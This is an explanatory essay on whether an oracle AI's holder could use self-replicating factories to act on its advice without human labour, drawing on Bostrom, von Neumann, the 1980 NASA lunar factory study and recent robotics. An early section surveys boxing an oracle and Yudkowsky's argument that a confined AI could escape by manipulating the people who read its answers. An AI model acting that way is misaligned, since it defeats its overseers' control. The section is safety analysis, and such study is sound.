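# Self-replicating factories as a way to act on an AI's advice without human labour

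## Why an AI that only answers questions still depends on people

An oracle is an AI system that answers questions but cannot act on the world itself, so people have to carry out its recommendations. A self-replicating production system is a set of machines that together can make another complete set, so the number of machines can grow without a matching increase in workers. An oracle's owner who lacked enough workers to act on its advice could ask it to design a production system that runs and copies itself, then leave the work to the machines.

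In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how an automaton could construct a copy of itself. The 1980 NASA study *Advanced automation for space missions* examined a lunar factory that would replicate itself and grow. Neither led to a working self-replicating factory.

### The oracle as a safer design

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted very capable AI systems by how they deal with their users. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-range objectives without waiting for commands.

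The main attraction of an oracle is that its builders can box it, meaning they can run it on isolated hardware with one channel for questions and answers. This is hardly possible for a machine that needs arms and raw materials to do its job. An oracle's goal can also be simpler, which is to give true answers and otherwise affect the world as little as possible. People can also check some of its answers. For example, a simple program may easily verify a mathematical proof that no human could find. Bostrom also suggested running several oracles that cannot communicate with one another and showing people only the answers they all agree on.

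Another safeguard is that a person has to act on the AI's answer. In *Superintelligence 15*, a summary for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) reports his suggestion that people ask a confined AI for blueprints instead of giving it tools of its own. People can then inspect a blueprint before building from it themselves. Bostrom thought the speed gained by removing this human step was hardly worth the lost safety.

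Others doubted that the design was as safe as it sounded. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an AI needs goals even to answer questions, since it has to decide what to learn and which of countless possible answers to look for. If the AI's goals differ from ours, a powerful search is dangerous however modest the output. He added that the AI could escape its confinement through the people who read its answers, because a clever enough system could manipulate them. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed the available methods of control and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

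An oracle that works exactly as intended gives accurate answers and has no aims of its own. Bostrom warned that even such an oracle would be a source of immense power for its holder, meaning the person, company or state that asks the questions and can act on the answers. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay argued that advice alone is a very slow way to affect the world because people still have to carry it out, so slow that a rival with an army of robots might overrun the cautious holder. The disagreement is partly about how much the need for people slows things down.

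### What a plan for a power plant leaves undone

Suppose a holder asks for a new kind of power plant, cheaper than any in existence, and receives a complete and correct design. The holder still needs construction crews, probably for years, before the plant can produce electricity. The crews need skills that may not exist yet, because nobody has welded these joints or run this reactor before, and even a good manual can't make up for that lack of practice. Someone has to pay for all this before the plant sells any power. A regulator has to license the design, a local authority has to approve the site, and the grid operator has to agree to a connection. Concrete also takes time to cure, and many of the tests have to be done in sequence.

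Keeping the design from competitors is another difficulty, because suppliers, inspectors and hundreds of employees will each see part of it. People must also be willing to cooperate. Engineers can resign, banks can refuse a loan, and a hostile government can stop the work with one order. The execution limits on a piece of advice are the labour, skill, time, money, secrecy and cooperation that people must supply before it has any physical effect.

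Plentiful intelligence does not by itself remove these limits. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when almost everyone involved wanted speed. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Research also needs laboratory equipment, pilot plants and experiments that have to be run one after another.

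MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they tried to calculate how much the need for physical inputs would slow it. They modelled research effort as a combination of thinking and physical inputs, and gave thinking a weight of 0.7, roughly the share of research spending that goes to labour. If the physical inputs do not grow at all, thinking has to grow about 43% faster (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) to sustain the same rate of progress. That is a modest increase, but in this equation extra thinking can make up for missing equipment without limit. In a footnote they tried a harsher equation, in which additional researchers soon run out of useful things to do. With that equation, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort yields only a little more than the tenfold speed-up they sought, even before they account for new ideas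 becoming harder to find.

Both equations concern discovery. Better ideas help less with production, since the thousandth power plant needs about as much steel as the first, even with a clever design. Advice can still make the crews better at their work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, estimates that AI direction of human workers, with better-run firms and more people moving into manual jobs, could raise physical output about tenfold. The amount of physical work people can do would limit any further increase.

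### Why the limits matter for a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the most extreme lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The level required depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It also distinguishes the power to dominate from the power to destroy, since a small group with the recipe for a terrible weapon might be able to threaten millions of people and still have no defence against retaliation.

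According to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant in the discussion thought this was too strict because a project that could overpower the main armies would not need to outproduce everyone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a firm that became dominant by producing things was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's.

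Advice about a single product comes nowhere near such a multiple if ordinary firms have to build the product with ordinary labour. Delay also matters. Bostrom compared six technologies that the twentieth century's rival superpowers valued for military or symbolic reasons, and found that the second country followed the first by between one month and five years. Forethought estimates that a new factory currently takes one to two years to build. An AI's holder who builds a brilliant design in the usual way could therefore use up much of the lead on construction, and suppliers and staff could leak the idea in the meantime.

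Advice that takes few people to carry out is a partial exception. Software is an obvious example, since whoever has a program can copy it at almost no cost and without help. But control of land, energy and armed force is physical, and a lead in software alone would at some point have to be converted into control of those things.

### Asking for the factory instead of the product

The holder could instead ask for the design of a production system that runs without workers and can build more of itself. The system might also build the power plant, but it would first build another production system.

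When people carry out an AI's advice, the human labour needed grows with the amount of output, whereas a self-replicating system needs most of its human labour at the start. Suppose one power plant takes 5,000 person-years of work. A thousand plants then take five million person-years, and better designs do little to reduce that total. Now suppose people need 50,000 person-years to set up a self-replicating system. Once it works, even the thousandth copy needs almost no human labour beyond supervision. These numbers are invented, but the contrast does not depend on them.

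MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that industry has never grown this way because machines have always needed people alongside them. A country that adds machines without adding workers soon gains little from the extra machines. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, the industrial base could extract its own materials, assemble its own robots and build its own factories. Forethought describes an array of machines, spread over many factories, that make parts for one another and replicate only as a group, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

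Some execution limits would remain. The system would still occupy land and emit waste, and a government could forbid the hundredth factory as easily as the first. The site might even become harder to keep secret as it spread. But the holder would no longer need to pay, train and persuade a workforce for every increase in capacity.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Capacity that can copy itself grows by doubling. After n doublings it is 2ⁿ times its starting size, which is 32 times after five doublings, 1,024 times after ten, and about a million times after twenty. Grace's 10,000-fold gain would take a little over thirteen doublings.

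The time capacity takes to double depends on its growth rate. If capacity grows continuously at a rate g, after a time t it is e^(gt) times its starting size. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the doubling time, T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693/g. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 0.693/0.03, or about 23 years, and takes about 230 years to double ten times. A system growing at 69.3% a year doubles every year, so it takes ten years to double ten times.

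In June 1979, a working group at a NASA workshop in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, applied this arithmetic to the idea of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, for satellites that would generate 500 gigawatts (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The group assumed an initial investment of about $1 billion and 100 tons of machinery landed on the lunar surface. The machinery would need 6,000 years at a fixed rate of production, but less than 20 if it first made copies of itself.

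A rough calculation shows where such a difference comes from. The original plant would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, which is about 167 tons a year, so it makes its own weight in solar cells about every seven months. This illustration assumes that the plant needs a full year to copy itself, since machinery is harder to make than solar cells, and that every copy does the same. Whoever holds the plant then has to choose how long to keep copying before switching to solar cells.

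| Doublings before the switch | Plants | Years spent copying | Years spent making cells | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 187.5 | 192.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 23.4 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

The project would produce no solar cells for the first several years, and half of all the plants would appear in the last year of copying. Even at five years per doubling, ten doublings and the production run after them would take about 56 years, less than a hundredth of 6,000 years.

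Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, took the idea to a San Francisco audience a few months later. He said that the usual way of establishing industry in space would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas 100 tons of self-copying machinery might grow enough in 20 years to make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. He believed engineers could develop the machinery in about a decade. NASA's next leaders declined to fund the work. The workshop's figures depend on the assumption that a plant can copy itself, so they are not evidence that one can. Freitas and Merkle note that nobody had yet turned the theory into an engineering design.

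Whether an oracle's holder could benefit from self-replicating factories depends first on whether the machines can make all their own parts, including computer chips, from local materials. People would also have to build the first factory, under all the execution limits that later copies would escape. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a relatively gradual start for this reason. The doubling time matters just as much. Forethought tentatively estimates it at about a year for early self-replicating robots, compared with 23 years for an economy growing at 3% a year. A factory without workers would still need someone or something to direct it, which an oracle that can only answer questions cannot do.

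## How a machine can build a copy of itself

### Two old objections

The first people to write about self-copying machines wanted to show that the idea was absurd. René Descartes argued in the 1630s and 1640s that animals are machines, and his opponents replied that machines cannot have young. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin tell this story in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their 2020 history of the subject. *Advanced automation for space missions* lists several objections that people were still making in 1980.

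Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and some have evolved into far more complicated ones. Machines, however, seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. An assembly line can make a car, for example, but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Von Neumann saw the reasoning behind this view. A machine seems to need a complete description of its product and the equipment to follow that description, so it must be more complicated than the product. If that were always true, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last. In his lectures, which his colleague Arthur Burks published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann remarked that it can seem obvious either that complexity must decrease or that it need not, depending on which examples one has in mind.

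Another objection was that a machine could not carry a complete description of itself. The description would be one of the machine's parts, so it would have to include a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts and its description is a chain with five links for every part. The first 5,000 links describe the original parts, the next 25,000 describe those 5,000 links, the next 125,000 describe those 25,000, and the chain never ends. The machine could examine itself instead of carrying a description, but then it would need a way to examine the part that does the examining.

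### The constructor, the copier and the controller

Von Neumann answered both objections in a September 1948 lecture, published in 1951 as *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a machine in a large container where many simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, float around. The machine follows instructions on a tape, which is a chain of the same kinds of parts. In one version, a link with a side piece attached stands for 1 and a bare link stands for 0.

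The machine has three units:

- The constructor reads a tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes.
- The copier duplicates a tape link by link, without following the instructions on it.
- The controller runs the constructor and then the copier. It puts the new tape into the new machine and sets the machine loose.

Von Neumann took the idea for the constructor from Alan Turing, who had shown that one computer can imitate any other if given a description of it. The constructor builds the machine described on the tape instead of imitating it.

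Now suppose the tape describes these three units. The constructor builds a second set of units, with an empty place for a tape. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller inserts the duplicate there. The second machine and its tape are identical to the first, so it can do everything the first did. If D stands for the three units and φ(D) for the tape that describes them, then D + φ(D) builds another D + φ(D).

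The regress ends because the machine uses the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it. In the example above, the tape needs only the 5,000 links that describe the 1,000 parts. The links themselves need no description, because the copier can match them directly, one at a time. The design also avoids circularity, because a designer can finish the three units before writing the tape, and adding the tape does not change the units it describes. As Freitas and Merkle point out, biologists later found that living cells use their DNA in the same two ways.

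The machine needs the copier as much as the constructor. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that without a copier, a constructor that has its own description can build another constructor, but the offspring has no description and cannot reproduce unless someone outside supplies one.

Von Neumann thought it would be harder for the copier to duplicate the whole machine directly than to copy a chain of instructions. A chain has only one order, but the parts of a machine connect in every direction, so it is difficult to keep track of which ones the copier has already checked. In the 1970s, Richard Laing, who later led the NASA study's work on replication, showed that copying by inspection is still possible in theory. In one of his schemes, a working machine reads an identical, switched-off machine twice and builds one working copy and one switched-off copy.

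The design also answers the objection about complexity. The constructor needs a description as complicated as the thing it builds, and the copier only produces more of what it already has, so neither refutes the objection alone. Together they make a machine as complicated as the original. Von Neumann concluded that the objection holds only for machines below some minimum size. Above that size, a machine can build its equal or something more complicated. He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

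A factory owner wants other products as well as copies of the factory. Von Neumann showed that the tape can describe another product, which he called F, along with the three units. Each machine then builds a copy of itself and one F, and the copy does the same because it has the same tape. F can be any machine that can be built from the available parts. An accidental change to the tape usually stops the machine from reproducing, but if the change is in the section that describes F, the machine still reproduces and makes a different product.

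### Four properties of a self-reproducing machine

*Advanced automation for space missions* lists four properties that von Neumann wanted such a machine to have.

1. *Logical universality* is the ability to carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can, given the right program. The machine needs this to process complicated instructions.
2. *Construction capability* is the ability to handle information, energy and materials of the kinds that the machine itself consists of. An ordinary computer lacks this, since it puts out symbols and cannot make circuits.
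3. *Constructional universality* is the ability to build any machine of finite size from a given set of parts, if there are enough of each. A machine with this ability is a universal constructor.
4. *Self-reproduction* follows if the universal constructor consists of those same parts and has a description of itself.

A constructor is "universal" only relative to a given set of parts. A machine that could make every possible plastic object would be universal in plastic, but it could not copy itself if it had a steel motor. Freitas and Merkle cite a related warning from the researcher Barry McMullin that a constructor is not necessarily one of the machines it can build. He also thought self-copying requires far less than universality. A machine that can build only itself and a few products would still reproduce, which might be enough for a factory owner.

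### A sea of parts and a grid of cells

Von Neumann's machine in a container of floating parts became known as the kinematic model, because it deals with movement and position. He described it only informally. Burks reconstructed a list of its eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann speak in June 1948. Four handle signals. The other four are a rigid girder, a device that welds parts together, a device that separates them, and a "muscle" that shrinks to zero length when a signal reaches it.

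The machine identifies a part by touching it. If a signal passes through, the part is one of the signal-handling kinds, and if the part contracts, it is a muscle. In the NASA team's description, the machine throws back any part it doesn't need and picks up another until it finds the right one. Von Neumann left out fuel and energy, although he thought of adding a battery to the list later.

This was too loose for a mathematical proof. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the container with a grid of square cells. Von Neumann developed this suggestion into a model in which each cell is always in one of 29 states. One state is blank, sixteen carry signals in the four directions, four combine or delay signals, and eight occur only briefly, while a blank cell is changing into one of the other kinds. At each step, a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its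 four neighbours.

On this grid, von Neumann designed a computer, a memory for the tape, and a constructing arm. The arm is a path of active cells that extends into a blank region and turns the cells at its tip into whatever the tape specifies. The machine first builds its offspring in an inactive form. It then copies the tape into the offspring's memory, switches the offspring on and withdraws the arm. The proof covers every inactive pattern of cells, including the machine's own inactive form, so the machine can copy itself.

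Taylor and Dorin report in *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of their history, that one machine and its tape would take up about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the 1950s could simulate. Umberto Pesavento, whom Freitas and Merkle describe as a high-school student at the time, presented the first working version forty years later in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995). The tape was so long that even then he did not have enough computing power to run the whole replication process.

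The grid made the proof possible but has little in common with a factory. To move an object, the machine has to erase it in one place and recreate it in another. All the cells change at the same moment, however far apart they are. The machine cannot examine an unfamiliar cell, so it has to assume the building site is blank, and one stray signal can spoil the work.

### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann proved that a machine can copy itself without logical contradiction. A finite machine with a finite tape can build another that is just as complicated, and its descendants can keep doing the same indefinitely. This refutes the claim that a self-replicating factory is impossible in principle, but it does little to show whether engineers could build one.

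The main omission in both models is how the parts are made. The machine is supplied with finished parts, so nobody has to mine ore, refine metal or make a muscle. Von Neumann said that by starting this way one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. Making every part from raw materials is called the problem of closure.

He also warned that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are nearly complete machines. The NASA team imagined a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Parts can also be too small, since a designer who starts from atoms will get stuck on problems in physics and chemistry before reaching any question about machines.

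Von Neumann's theory also leaves out energy and repair. Taylor and Dorin point out that his machine cannot maintain itself, so outside damage could easily stop it. A factory that runs for decades without workers would have to fix its own breakdowns. The theory assumes that the first machine already exists, so it does not help with the labour of building one.

According to *More Recent Developments*, a further chapter by Taylor and Dorin, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse argued in 1967 that a self-copying machine should be judged by its *Rahmen*, or frame, which is everything it needs from its surroundings, including prefabricated parts, tools, energy and information. A machine with a simpler frame is more independent. Zuse began to build an automatic assembly machine as a first step, but he gave it up in 1974, apparently before it worked. His test is useful for assessing the machines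 that researchers have built since, because a robot can copy itself quite easily if people supply the difficult parts.

### Robots that assemble copies of themselves

Gregory Chirikjian and Jackrit Suthakorn of Johns Hopkins University ran one of the first experimental programmes on self-replicating robots, from 2001 to 2003. Freitas and Merkle report that Chirikjian and Suthakorn defined self-replication as a robot assembling an exact working copy of itself from passive components. This definition does not specify how complicated the components may be.

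In spring 2002, students on a one-semester course built several such robots from Lego kits. Freitas and Merkle describe four, each of which assembled a copy of itself from three to five large pieces. One piece was usually the controller, a complete small computer. The students used a walled arena of one square metre, and some designs depended on fixtures in it, such as a tunnel with a wedge on its ceiling that one robot used to force a connector into place. People drove all the robots by remote control. By 2003 the group had a robot that could do the assembly without a driver, though still from ready-made pieces in a prepared setting.

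Hod Lipson's group, then at Cornell University, reported a different design in 2005. Their robot was a tower of four identical cubes, each with its own motor, processor and electromagnets. The tower could bend, pick up new cubes and stack them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. No one steered it, but it only had to stack four ready-made cubes, which the researchers supplied at fixed points where it could find them.

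Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group has worked on robots that collect loose parts. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join together with magnets. Each weighs 280 grams and costs more than $200 in materials. Six modules on a sloping track joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star. These combined and folded into a tetrahedron, which picked up a seventh module and, using it as a walking stick, walked downhill about two-thirds faster.

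This robot grew by absorbing modules, which is easier than reproducing. Wyder and colleagues also had a finished robot reach through a slot in a platform and lift a flat group of modules so that they could close into a new tetrahedron. The new tetrahedron lacked the first robot's walking stick, so it was not yet a complete copy. An operator controlled the modules from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The researchers needed 61 trials to find a setup that worked well, and the final setup produced three tetrahedra in ten attempts. In 2,000 computer simulations with random commands, the modules often formed flat shapes but never a tetrahedron.

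The group's newest experiment does produce a complete copy. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made one robot from three identical modules and another from five. Each module contains two motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets. An operator watches the robot and steers it towards the spare modules by commanding one step forward, left turn or right turn at a time. The robot picks up as many modules as it already has. The new modules then fold into shape and break away in a programmed sequence, leaving two robots of the same design.

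Zhang and colleagues report one success with each robot and have not tested whether the offspring can reproduce. The spare modules on the floor already had their software installed, so the parent did not have to copy it. The 2026 robots are made of parts no simpler than those of the 2005 cubes. They can collect scattered parts instead of visiting fixed supply points, but a person has to steer them.

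Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the operator with sensors and automatic control. This seems realistic because the Johns Hopkins group and Lipson's earlier team had already done without an operator in simpler surroundings. Even with better software, though, the machine would still need to be supplied with motors and batteries.

### Printed parts and living parts

The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005. A RepRap is a cheap 3D printer that can print many of the plastic parts for another RepRap, whereas the laboratory robots only assemble parts made elsewhere. A RepRap's owner still has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the new printer by hand. Taylor and Dorin noted in 2020 that no 3D printer could yet produce a complete robot unaided, because the electronics, motors and power source all need different materials.

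Xenobots, a biological case, are clusters of frog cells less than a millimetre across that researchers shaped with the help of a computer program. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that xenobots could not replicate, but later that year Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that they could. The clusters swam around a dish and pushed loose cells into heaps, and some of the heaps grew into new swimming clusters that did the same. The process lasted a few generations at most, and the researchers had to supply fresh cells each time.

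The xenobots got further than the robots in that their offspring also reproduced. But the xenobots were built from living cells, which are far more complicated than motorised cubes and come with their own chemical machinery. Von Neumann had warned that choosing whole organisms as parts would leave nothing to explain, and using frog cells comes close to that.

None of these machines has made a complete working copy of itself from raw materials. None has made the motors, batteries or computer chips a copy needs, or kept reproducing for generation after generation without people supplying the parts.

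## Making every part from raw materials

The laboratory robots could copy themselves only because people gave them finished motors, batteries and chips. A factory that grows without workers would have to make these things itself, starting from ore or soil. Closure is the degree to which a production system can supply the materials, parts, energy and operations needed to copy itself. A system with full closure takes in only raw materials and natural energy such as sunlight.

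### Three tests, and a parts list that may never end

The team that wrote *Advanced automation for space missions*, the 1980 NASA study, imagined taking a factory apart down to the last screw. They then asked three questions about the pieces:

1. Can the factory make every kind of part?
2. Can it make enough of each kind?
3. Can it make them fast enough to finish a copy in the planned time?

A workshop that can make a good bearing might still fail because it has enough steel for only fifty or takes a week to make each one. The power plant also has to produce enough energy to build another power plant, and the factory's computers have to run the construction work. A factory that makes all its own parts still depends on human labour if people steer its machines by radio.

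When a factory can't make one of its own parts, its designer can add a machine that makes it, but that machine may also contain parts the factory can't make. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires on average r further kinds that are not yet on the list. Those 1,000r kinds require 1,000r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is 1,000 × (1 + r + r² + ...) = 1,000/(1 − r), which is 2,000 kinds for r = 0.5 and 10,000 for r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't reach closure.

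In practice r should fall as the list grows, because a new lathe uses many of the same screws, shafts and wires as the machines already there. Georg von Tiesenhausen, a NASA engineer on the team, and a colleague had argued that the list must end. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and one machine can make many kinds, so a finite set of machines can make them all. Human industry as a whole already makes all its own parts, but it covers the planet and relies on human workers. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

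### The 100-ton lunar seed

A seed factory is the first working installation, built by outsiders, from which later copies grow. The NASA team designed one that would land on the Moon, unfold into a disc 120 metres across and expand outwards. The team's estimates for its main functions follow.

| Function | Equipment | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Robots that dig and haul soil | 4.4 |
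| Paving | Robots that melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Materials processing | Chemical plants that extract elements from soil | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | Casting and laser-cutting machines | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly and repair | Robots, vehicles and a warehouse | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Power | A roof of solar cells over the whole disc | 22 |
| Control and navigation | A central computer and radio beacons | 3.2 |
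| Total | | 63.1 to 145.6 |

Mining robots would dig a circular pit around the disc-shaped factory and carry the soil inside. Chemical plants would separate the minerals and use hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements. Fabrication machines would turn the metals into parts, and assembly robots would build new machines from these parts at the edge of the disc.

The team expected the seed to use about 1.7 megawatts, mostly for chemical processing, although their estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. After a year of unpacking, the seed would make another 100 tons of machinery every working year. In the study's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a typical lunar site is dark half the time.

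The team chose the 100-ton mass and the one-year copying time in advance, partly because 100 tons was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. They then checked that rough estimates for the machines were consistent with those choices, so the figures do not show that a 100-ton factory could copy itself in a year. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-ton installation that would copy its main equipment in 90 days. That equipment consisted of a chemical plant, a machine shop and a launcher for lunar material, which is much less than a complete factory.

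*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, assumes that parts weigh 0.1 kg on average, so the seed would contain about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds. The team selected four of some 300 widely used manufacturing techniques: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour in thin sheets, drawing fibres from molten rock, and cutting with lasers. To make a million parts in a year, the casting robot would have to prepare a mould about every 30 seconds. This seemed feasible to the team because most parts would either have a simple shape or have a pattern ready for the robot to use.

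But the NASA design never passed the first of its own three tests, because nobody drew up the list of parts. The team estimated that the work would take tens of thousands of hours, so they argued from a general list of items that most machines contain, such as bolts, shafts and pipes. They also left making electronics to a separate study. The appendix puts the electronics plant at 7 tons, but the main report lists it at 3 tons and leaves it out of the total mass.

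### The cost of the last few per cent

It is easier to calculate whether the soil contains the right elements. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of product is the element's share of the product, divided by its share of the soil and by the fraction of it that the plant extracts. The NASA team assumed the plant would extract 93%.

Suppose a machine is 20% aluminium and 1% copper, and the plant recovers 93% of each metal from the soil it processes. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so each kilogram of the machine needs about 3.2 kg of soil for its aluminium. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so the same kilogram needs about 750 kg of soil for its copper. The plant can extract both metals from the same soil, so the robots only have to dig enough for the element that needs the most, which here is the 750 kg for copper.

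The team did this calculation for three mixtures of materials. Their design for the seed used only 18 elements and needed 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product. A mixture of 28 elements, based on average human use of materials, needed 1,631 kg. A mixture of 84 elements, based on US industrial consumption, needed 2,984 kg. A 100-ton copy would take 4,500 tons of soil with the simplest mixture and almost 300,000 tons with the most varied.

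In all three cases, however, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough to supply more than 90% of the product. The team estimated that full closure would require processing 10 to 1,000 times as much soil. They concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest from Earth. Engineers call such imports vitamin parts because the system needs only small amounts but can't do without them.

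A factory that can't make all its own parts has to import more as it grows. A 100-ton seed that doubles ten times becomes 102,400 tons of machinery, of which 102,300 tons are new. If the factory makes 95% of the new machinery by weight, it has to import the other 5%, or about 5,100 tons.

| Share made locally | Imports for the first doubling (tons) | Imports for the tenth doubling (tons) | Imports over ten doublings (tons) |
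|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 |
| 95% | 5 | 2,560 | 5,115 |
| 99% | 1 | 512 | 1,023 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 51 | 102 |

Importing 5 tons for the first copy is much less than landing another 100-ton seed. But at 5 tons per copy, the tenth doubling requires 2,560 tons of imports. Even a factory that makes 99.9% of its own mass would import more than the weight of the original seed over those ten doublings.

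The table also leaves out wear. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) models a space settlement where part of each year's new equipment has to replace worn-out machines. With 3,000 tons of new equipment a year, wear lengthened the build-up from 9 years to about 13. With 1,000 tons a year, the settlement never reached its planned size.

### Why chips, bearings and special chemicals are hard to make

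The share of its own mass that a factory can make is a poor guide to how independent it is. As Turyshev points out, extra structural material can't replace a missing sensor or catalyst, so a factory that makes 99% of its own mass may still stop completely without the other 1%.

Computer chips are the clearest example of a part that a self-replicating factory would struggle to make. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on lunar self-replication for many years. In his 2016 paper *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, he put the cost of a modern chip factory at about $10 billion. Such a factory uses around 30 complex physical and chemical processes and keeps large stocks of chemicals. He considered it totally infeasible to include one in a self-replicating system.

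The chips for one copy of the seed might weigh very little, but a chip plant needs at least one of every machine in the production line, however few chips it makes. Many of those machines also need extremely pure materials and extremely accurate parts that nothing else in the factory uses. Each of these machines therefore adds many new kinds of part to the list, which pushes r up towards 1.

The factory would also need special machines to grind and measure precision bearings. According to the NASA appendix, plaster casting would be accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre on small parts, but the balls and grooves of a good bearing have to be accurate to roughly a thousandth of a millimetre.

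The main difficulty in making chemicals is often that an element is scarce. The seed would need fluorine for its acid, and carbon and hydrogen for plastic seals and lubricants. Lunar soil contains 174 parts per million of fluorine, 104 of carbon and 55 of hydrogen, according to the NASA team. The factory would have to recover almost all the acid it used, and each new copy would need a fresh supply.

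Ellery proposes a simpler machine, with as few materials, kinds of part and manufacturing processes as possible. He starts with the electric motor, because lathes, drills, pumps and digging machines are largely arrangements of motors. His first printed motor had too much friction between its plastic parts. By 2016 he had printed the steel layers of a more conventional motor, but its wire coils still had to be wound and assembled separately. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), he still regarded printed motors as the key to a self-replicating machine on the Moon.

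For electronics, Ellery proposes vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. In *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*, he explains that tubes need little more than nickel, tungsten, glass and the alloy Kovar, and that a lunar factory could make all of these. Tungsten may be harder to obtain than this suggests, because the NASA study puts it at 0.36 parts per million of the soil, so one gram would take about three tons of soil. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, accepts that full closure would also require material from asteroids.

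Vacuum tubes also make it harder to run a factory without workers. The machines would have to recognise objects, plan their work and diagnose faults, which takes a great deal of computing in current robots. Ellery acknowledges that his approach rules out present-day computers and software. He hopes to use simple artificial neural networks instead, and his group has controlled a small rover with one. Running a whole factory is far more demanding, so a tube-based system might still need outside control even if it made all its own hardware.

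### Frosch's decade and the plan to close the gap in stages

Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, was more optimistic. According to Freitas and Merkle, he forecast in 1979 that development could take about a decade, and believed that the necessary technology already existed. The 1980 study examined the idea largely because he insisted. Its organisers had planned to avoid full self-replication because they considered it too controversial, but after Frosch joined their discussions in the third week, four participants formed a team to work on it.

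Frosch left NASA when the government changed in 1981, and the project lost its main supporter. Von Tiesenhausen proposed a new NASA study on how to achieve closure, but apparently nothing came of it. Charles Rosen, a leading robotics researcher, tried to interest the National Science Foundation and also failed. In June 1983 Frosch wrote that he knew of no one working seriously on the subject.

No one funded the programme, so the lack of a factory by 1990 does not refute the forecast. A decade still seems too short, because ten weeks of study had produced neither a list of parts nor a complete design for the electronics plant, and the robots of the time could not have done the assembly work.

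Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues took up the problem again at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), which first appeared in 2013. They argued that commercial industry had by then developed much of the technology that the 1980 team had asked for. Their plan starts with a small set of machines that can build cruder ones, rather than with a factory that can copy itself, and improves the local industry over six generations until it can make everything.

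The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tons. It includes diggers, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people steer from Earth. They build a second generation out of poor alloys, so each new machine weighs 2.5 times as much as the original. Later generations add plastics, better metals and more automation, while Earth continues to send electronics.

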